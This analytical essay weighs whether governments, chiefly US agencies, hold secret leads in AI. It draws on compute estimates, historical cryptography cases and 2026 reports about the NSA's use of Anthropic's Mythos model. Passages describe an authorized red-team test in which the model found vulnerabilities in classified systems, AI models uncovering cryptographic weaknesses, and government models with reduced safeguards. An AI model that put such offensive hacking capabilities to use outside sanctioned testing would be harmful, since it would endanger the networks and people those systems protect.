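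A whole program would also need more computing power than a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A copy of Grok 4 would only match a model from July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. One more year of that growth would bring the run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 800,000 H100s for 90 days and more than a gigawatt of power. Newer chips would reduce both the number of chips and the power needed, but a government using public methods would still need far more than 160,000 H100s to get ahead.

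### Would anyone notice the site?

Epoch AI looks for AI data centers by searching satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, then checking building and air-quality permits. According to its article *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a site on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers around two years to build.

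This search misses a lot. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is presumably commercial, but outsiders can't rule out that it includes a secret site. Sites below 100 MW are easier to miss, and every run in the table lasting 180 days or more would fit in one, except the 180-day 16-bit run. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

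Finding a building also doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI says that AI companies' agreements to rent space in other companies' data centers are often secret. A 225 MW site for an intelligence agency could look like any commercial data center under construction.

Failing to find a secret site is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders might not recognize one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a government has such a site. If outsiders would recognize it half the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 5%. If they would recognize it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

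A program on this scale would also need specialist staff, and their absence from public life can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same method would work less well for AI because companies already keep much of their research private, so a researcher who stops publishing may have joined OpenAI. Outsiders could still look for senior people who leave AI companies and don't reappear at another company or a university.

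### Who owns the computing power?

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the share of AI supercomputing power owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. Owners from both sectors shared the rest.

The largest known publicly owned machine was El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 22% of Colossus's computing power. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it could have trained a model of Grok 4's size in about eleven months, but the laboratory would have had to stop using it for nuclear weapons research, its main purpose.

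The dataset includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Pilz and colleagues think it probably covers government machines better than company ones, because governments are usually more open about their projects. This assumption is reasonable for scientific supercomputers but not for secret ones, so the 15% is a share of what researchers could find.

More recent figures also show companies far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It mentions US national laboratories among the other owners but gives no figure for governments. In December 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch AI tracks, used about 615,000, nearly four times what the 90-day run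 would need.

The US government is also buying more. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes plans for Solstice, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each chip does the work of about 2.3 H100s, Solstice could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine weeks. The machine's existence would be public, so an agency would only have to hide what it was running.

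### A reported chip shortage

The most direct evidence about the spy agencies' own computing power suggests that they have too little. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (May 2026), a New York Times report, said that a chip shortage was keeping the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified cloud networks, which lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, which still needed approval from Congress, and was redirecting another $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner.

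Officials said the White House responded to this shortage of modern chips by letting the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos, which can run on older chips. Agencies with a spare data center of modern chips could easily have avoided the shortage. The report therefore makes a secret frontier-scale program in these agencies less likely as of May 2026, but it relies on unnamed officials, who may not know about every secret program. A secret training run could even have been using the chips that others lacked.

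The report doesn't specify how much of the $9 billion was for testing models, but testing alone is unlikely to account for all of it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that all the tasks assigned to CAISI, the government's civilian testing center, would cost up to $84 million, less than a hundredth as much. Running models for thousands of analysts is a more likely use. The officials said the agencies wanted the chips for both testing and deployment.

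The $9 billion request is modest by the standards of AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, $9 billion would pay for a 300 MW training site, which is more than the 90-day run needs. If Congress approves the money and the agencies build the sites, outsiders will no longer be able to argue that the agencies lack the chips to train a large model.

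### What resource evidence cannot exclude

A government could have a lead without building a large site, most easily by adapting a company's model. If the further training took 1% of the computing used to train Grok 4, an agency could do it in 90 days with about 1,600 H100s and a little over 2 MW of power. The agency might not have to train anything. Defense One raises the possibility that the NSA could log in to a company's service, which an outsider looking for new data centers wouldn't notice.

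An agency could also rent computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, far less than the price of the hardware, because the same chips can do other work before and afterwards. The United States appropriated about $106 billion for intelligence in fiscal year 2024, so such a training run would cost less than 0.5% of that year's budget. Epoch AI also points out that a lot of the world's AI computing power isn't used by the leading AI companies, so an agency wouldn't have to take chips from OpenAI or Anthropic. It could train a model on public text in a commercial data center and add secret material later on its own network. The main risk would be that the cloud company's employees noticed an unusually large customer.

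An agency with a secret training method ten times as efficient as the public one could match Grok 4 in 90 days with 16,000 H100s and about 23 MW of power. Outsiders could not tell from the size of the site that the agency had such a method.

A narrow system might need even less. A system that only searches for weaknesses in one family of ciphers doesn't have to write essays or know history, so Grok 4 may be a poor guide to its size. Governments are also known to have had secret leads in cryptography, and three cases show what those leads looked like from outside.

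### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to share a secret key first. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, that this was unnecessary in principle, though he didn't have a practical method.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. In *A Note on Non-Secret Encryption*, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result, n. The sender turns the message into a number, m, and calculates the coded message, c:

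c = mⁿ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. As far as anyone knew, only someone who had the two primes could reverse the calculation in practice. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

American researchers made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, with a method much like Williamson's, in November 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which replaces the exponent n in Cocks's formula with a number the recipient can choose. GCHQ therefore had the idea almost seven years before the public did, and a working cipher more than three years before.

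GCHQ kept its discoveries secret for another two decades. It released the papers in December 1997, together with a history that Ellis had written in 1987. Public researchers had long since caught up on their own, and they learned only from GCHQ that it had once been ahead.

An agency can also make a discovery years early and fail to use it. GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. In a 1976 paper, Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt the whole approach because he could not prove it was secure.

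### Differential cryptanalysis and the DES cipher

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in consultation with the NSA. Its security depends heavily on eight tables of numbers called S-boxes. Neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how the designers chose those numbers, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

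In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers of this type. An attacker obtains the coded versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Certain differences between the coded versions turn up more often than by chance, and the attacker can use these patterns to work out parts of the key. The method worked very well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES. Their attack on full DES, published two years later, required about 140 trillion chosen messages. They also found that even small changes to the S-boxes could make DES much weaker.

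This suggested that the designers had known about the attack. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because explaining the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would have weakened an American advantage.

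The lead lasted about 16 years, from 1974 to 1990. The evidence had been public since DES came out, but outsiders misread it. They were right that the S-boxes contained a secret, but they mistook a protection against an attack they didn't know about for a hidden weakness.

Even this lead was narrow. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, another method of attack, which needed fewer messages to break DES. The designers don't appear to have prepared for it.

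DES is also the closest of the three cases to current AI, because a company made the discovery and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. An AI company could do the same with a new training method. The company would then be ahead of the public frontier, and outsiders might not know whether the government had the method too.

### The MD5 collision in Flame

In May 2012, security researchers announced that they had found Flame, spyware that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as a Windows update, using a forged certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

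The forgery exploited a weakness in MD5, an old way of fingerprinting files with hashes. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. Flame's makers used a chosen-prefix collision, in which an attacker starts with two different files and adds calculated data to each until their hashes match. Once they got Microsoft's system to sign a harmless certificate, they could copy the signature onto a harmful one.

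Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, detected the collision from the harmful certificate without having the other file. *Counter-cryptanalysis* (2013) explains that he could do this because collision attacks leave recognizable patterns in the hash calculation. The patterns in Flame's certificate didn't match any published attack, so Flame's makers must have had a method of their own.

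It is much less clear that Flame's makers were ahead of public researchers. Stevens and two colleagues had published their own chosen-prefix attack on MD5 in 2007. In 2008, he and a larger team used an improved version and a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. The forged certificate in Flame dates from February 2010, so Flame's makers had kept their method secret for at least two years, but public researchers had already done something very similar. The makers might have developed their method before 2007, which would mean they once had a lead, but outsiders can't infer this from the certificate's date.

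These dates show how long each lead lasted:

| Discovery | Secret discovery | Public match | Lead | How outsiders learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years | GCHQ released its papers in 1997 |
| Working public-key cipher | November 1973 | 1977 | More than 3 years | GCHQ released its papers in 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years | Coppersmith confirmed it in 1994 |
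| Flame's MD5 collision | February 2010 or earlier | 2007–2008, by a different method | None established | Stevens analyzed the malware in 2012 |

### How far the analogy goes

Cryptography shows that agencies can keep a discovery secret for decades, but it is a poor guide to whether they could secretly build a frontier model. Ellis recalled that once he had asked the right question, he needed only a few minutes to prove that public-key cryptography was possible. A few employees can do that kind of work with pencils and paper, but training a model of Grok 4's size requires a substation and tens of thousands of chips, even if the run lasts a year.

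The agencies also had most of the specialists. Few people outside government studied cryptography seriously in 1970, so few could rediscover what GCHQ knew. Today AI companies employ much of the relevant workforce and compete to find the same improvements. The NSA had to reach an understanding only with IBM, but a government that wanted to stop others from rediscovering a training method today would have to silence several rival companies and their foreign competitors.

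The analogy is more convincing for a secret algorithm or a narrow system. A small team could think of a better training method just as Cocks thought of a better cipher. But Cocks could check much of his work with mathematics, while AI researchers usually have to train models to test an idea. An idea that helps a small model may also not help a large one. Developing a secret AI algorithm would therefore probably take more computing power than developing a secret cipher, though perhaps not enough for outsiders to notice.

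The lengths of past secret leads are also a poor guide to how long one in AI would last. Public researchers took 16 years to find differential cryptanalysis, but in 2026 the best open-weight models were typically less than a year behind the closed ones. That gap suggests that a secret lead based on ordinary methods would be short. It can't show how long a completely different method might stay secret, because open and closed models mostly use related methods.

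Three cases are also too few, and too unusual, to show how long a secret lead typically lasts. Historians know about them because an agency opened its files, a designer published an explanation or someone caught the malware. The list leaves out leads that are still secret and times when an agency was behind and had no reason to tell anyone. It therefore can't show how often agencies are ahead.

A secret AI lead might also leave traces that are harder to interpret. Stevens could show from one certificate that Flame's makers had used an unpublished method, but investigators who found a sophisticated new exploit in captured malware might not be able to tell whether a government AI, a commercial model or a person had written it. When US agencies announced in December 2026 that new discoveries affected some encryption, they said AI companies had made them, but an anonymous exploit would come with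 no such attribution.

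## Does the public record show a government lead today?

No known published test compares a classified government system with public frontier models. The case for a government lead therefore rests on interviews, claims by unnamed officials and a few official statements. Most of this evidence describes agencies trying to get what AI companies already have. The main exception is that parts of the US government have used models during early access, when the public could not.

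### Is the Pentagon's Claude generations ahead?

The boldest claim comes from an anonymous post on the Reddit forum r/singularity, also reposted as *Anthropic's Custom Claude Model For The Pentagon Is 1-2 Generations Ahead*. The poster thought the military was "almost certainly" running a custom Claude generations ahead of the public one, and guessed that it was Claude Opus 5 or 5.5. Anthropic released public models with both names later in 2026. The poster cited no inside source and started from an interview that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to CBS on February 27, 2026, hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

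Amodei claimed much less in his CBS News interview, published as *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said that Anthropic was the first company to put its models on "the classified cloud" and the first to make custom models for national security. He had made both claims a day earlier in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). In the interview, he never described the custom models as newer, larger or more capable than the public ones.

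The poster also misquotes Amodei as confirming that the custom models had "revolutionized and radically accelerated" what the military can do. Amodei said that the technology "can radically accelerate" what the military does, and that admirals and generals had told him it had "revolutionized" their work. Neither remark compares the Pentagon's Claude with the public one. Officers who had no AI tools before might well say the same about an ordinary commercial model.

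Amodei was explaining how AI differs from an established technology such as aircraft when he said that the computation going into AI models doubles every four months. The poster took this as a sign of a hidden lead, but that eightfold annual growth also benefits the models that the public can buy.

The poster added the rest, including the claim that the Pentagon could devote all the computing power on its classified cloud to a single customer. That would give the model more computing power for inference without making it a newer model, and the chip shortage reported in May makes it doubtful that so much is available. The poster also claimed that AI companies are always at least a generation ahead of what they have released. Companies do hold back better models, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model in 2025, but this doesn't show that Anthropic gave one to the Pentagon.

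The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to supply what it needs. The poster's most interesting argument is that officials would not go so far over "a glorified chatbot." The threat is good evidence that the Pentagon needed Claude, but that may have been because it had no replacement ready. Anthropic was then the only company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News.

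Seven weeks before the interview, Hegseth had written that his department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He was writing about the whole department, including its unclassified systems, so he may not have meant Claude. But the complaint would be odd if the department's main classified model were a generation ahead of public models.

### How long agencies wait for commercial models

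Microsoft's GPT-4 project shows how far a classified copy can lag behind the public model. The public got GPT-4 in March 2023, and US intelligence agencies got their copy about 14 months later, in May 2024. Business Insider reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project, so work must have started around November 2022, before GPT-4 was public.

In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth tried to shorten the wait by telling the department's AI office to work with vendors so that it could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He also made deployment within that time a primary criterion for buying models. The passage is headed "AI Model Parity", and parity is the most the target could achieve. If the department took the full 30 days each time, it would trail the public for a month after every new release.

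The target doesn't show how fast the department actually became. Four months later, in May, the chip shortage was reportedly keeping the NSA, which belongs to the department, from using the newest versions of ChatGPT on its classified cloud, so at least part of the department seems to have been missing the target. The memo also mentions classified annexes on special initiatives, so its public text can't rule out a secret program with different aims.

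In May 2026, eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, agreed to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department said in its announcement that it wanted to avoid being locked in to one vendor, and that American leadership in AI depends on "a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". The department evidently expects most of its staff to use commercial AI. The agreements are weaker evidence about a small secret program, because an agency with a much better system would probably limit it to a few people and still buy commercial models for everyone else.

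Amodei told CBS that uniformed officers expected the loss of Claude to set them back "six months, 12 months, maybe longer". The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, seven to eight months after the dispute became public. Officers with an equally good government system would not have expected such a delay. But Amodei was in a dispute with the Pentagon when he relayed this, and officers in the field may not know about a secret system elsewhere.

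### How the NSA got Mythos and partly lost it

The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that an agency has been ahead of the public. Axios reported that the NSA was using the model, Anthropic's strongest, in April, even though the Defense Department had moved to cut off the company in February. The White House was also discussing wider government use of the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security.

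The government would have had less reason to negotiate with a company it had blacklisted if it had a better hacking model of its own. But the NSA's interest doesn't prove that it had nothing better, because part of its job is to defend networks, and it would want to test any model that hackers might soon be able to use.

Other agencies had less access. In April, Axios reported that CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks, didn't have Mythos Preview, although more than 40 companies and organizations did. Some private companies were therefore ahead of part of the government in access to this model.

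Export controls led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. According to DiMolfetta, some NSA analysts learned then that they would lose access, though the agency might be able to keep using earlier versions. An unnamed official said that the NSA's red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos. Their authority to use it came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program, which had grown to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

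The interruption may have been brief. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic resume supplying the models to specific trusted partners. But an agency that ran its own copy of Mythos 5 would probably not have lost access when Anthropic withdrew it, so the analysts' arrangement looks more like early access than a classified government system. An earlier version of Mythos might count as such a system, since the report about the chip shortage suggests that the NSA could run Mythos on its own older chips.

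### The Mythos test on classified systems

On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

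Other reports support the milder version. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He also posted that an official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. Tom's Hardware describes an authorized internal test in which the red team combined Mythos with other tools, so those tools or the people using them may account for part of the result.

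Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than finding it. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 earned partial credit for many attacks but never ran arbitrary code on the target.

If Warner was right, the agencies' existing tools had left nearly all of their classified systems open to an attack that took hours. An agency with a better AI hacking system would have had a strong reason to try it on its own networks first and fix the flaws it found. Warner's version is therefore evidence against a secret lead in hacking, but not proof. A small offensive unit that doesn't test American networks might have the better system, or the agencies might have known about the flaws and not yet fixed them.

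The milder version supports much less, because ordinary scanning software can also find vulnerabilities in a large network within hours. To judge whether Mythos did something the agencies' own tools could not, outsiders would need to know how many of the flaws were new to the agencies, how serious they were, and how long the same team would have taken without Mythos. Neither Warner nor the official gave those details in their reported remarks.

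The test may not have required Mythos. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wanted the export controls lifted, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Many of them also said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

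### The December cryptography warning

On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other agencies issued a statement about the AI companies' discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use. They judged that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

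Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic explained in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. They made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the government. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

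Breaking codes is one of the NSA's main jobs, but here the companies told the agency about the weaknesses. If the NSA had an AI codebreaker well ahead of the companies', we would expect it to have found the weaknesses first. The episode is therefore some of the most suggestive evidence against a secret government lead in codebreaking.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the NSA may have found the weaknesses first and kept quiet. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, calls them "previously unknown", but outsiders can't tell what the NSA already knew. If the agency had been using one of them to read foreign messages, it would have had good reason to act as though it had learned of them from the companies. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for years for a similar reason.

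The NSA's advice doesn't settle the matter either. The agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin point out that it didn't describe those methods as broken. None of them had been approved for national security systems. The NSA was already urging a move to stronger encryption because of quantum computers, which is a simpler explanation than that it had known about the weaknesses for years.

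The size of the discoveries is also uncertain. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, took the matter more seriously. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, as quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. His briefing also means the government isn't the only outsider with some knowledge of the discoveries.

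OpenAI and Anthropic didn't say how much of the work their models did, how many attempts the models needed, or whether a public model could have done the same with enough effort. The discoveries therefore don't establish that even the companies' unreleased models have a qualitative lead over public ones. The joint statement doesn't specify whether both companies found the same weakness. If they did, any lead the NSA had from knowing about it would have been hard to keep, because two teams had rediscovered it within months.

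### Are undisclosed models two months ahead?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimates that in early 2026 the undisclosed models at top AI companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It gives no source or calculation for this figure.

Its main example is OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That gap is twice the estimate, and OpenAI had already disclosed o3 when it began. The example also measures how long the public waited for one particular model, but a lead over the public frontier ends when any public model catches up, which can happen much sooner. For example, GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's range The Last Ones within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement.

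Two months is a plausible guess, but it would be hard to check with a general index. At about 15 ECI points a year, two months of progress is about 2.5 points, while Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 alone is about 11 points wide. The gap may also have grown since early 2026. The institute thinks it is probably widening because companies now give security partners access before the public gets it.

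The estimate describes the companies' lead, and a government would share it only if it got each model as soon as the company finished training it. The institute complains that officials have limited knowledge of undisclosed models and cannot see what some developers are building, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. The institute wants companies to disclose more, so it has a reason to stress this problem. If it is right, the US government is usually behind the companies' most advanced models.

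### Which kinds of government lead are plausible?

**Early access.** Parts of the US government have very probably been ahead of the public at times. If the reports are right, the NSA had Mythos Preview in April 2026, when no public model had completed The Last Ones. That may have been a qualitative lead in hacking for a few weeks, but Anthropic had the model first and dozens of other organizations also had access. It is less clear what the agencies had in December, because OpenAI and Anthropic described reporting weaknesses to the government, which they could do without giving it the models that found them.

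**Fewer safeguards.** The government probably also has models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude Gov refuses less often, and Hegseth's memo calls for models without usage policies that could limit lawful military work. The practical benefit may have been small. Amodei told CBS that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody on the ground had run into either of the two restrictions it was defending. The benefit could grow in codebreaking, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and an agency's version might not have them.

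The public evidence can't settle whether the government leads in **narrow specialist systems**. An agency could have a superb system for one family of ciphers, one dialect or one type of radar without any trace of it appearing in the sources above. Warner's account of the Mythos test is some evidence against a lead in network attacks, and the December disclosures are some evidence against one in codebreaking, but neither bears on dialects or radar.

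Nothing in this evidence suggests that the US government has trained a general model better than the companies' best. In his memo, Hegseth plans to draw on "hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" for computing power, and officials have bargained with, threatened and signed agreements with companies to get their models. A secret government model of this kind is therefore unlikely. But these clues are not independent. Nearly all of them come from how agencies buy and use commercial AI, so they could all be misleading if a secret program were hidden from the people who do that work.

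### Britain and China

The public record contains little evidence about Britain. When Microsoft launched its GPT-4 service for American spies in 2024, The Stack reported in its headline that GCHQ did not sound enthusiastic about the technology. That suggests what the agency's attitude was then, but reveals little about what it has built since. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. The alliance could have issued that warning whether or not its members had better systems of their own.

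The evidence about American agencies doesn't show what AI the Chinese government has. Chinese companies' best open-weight models trail the American frontier by several months on most measures, so a Chinese agency that only installed one of them would be behind too. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, officials worried that military intelligence users in China or Russia might deploy them, according to the America First Policy Institute. American officials would have less reason to worry if they believed those services already had better models, but they may not know what those services have.
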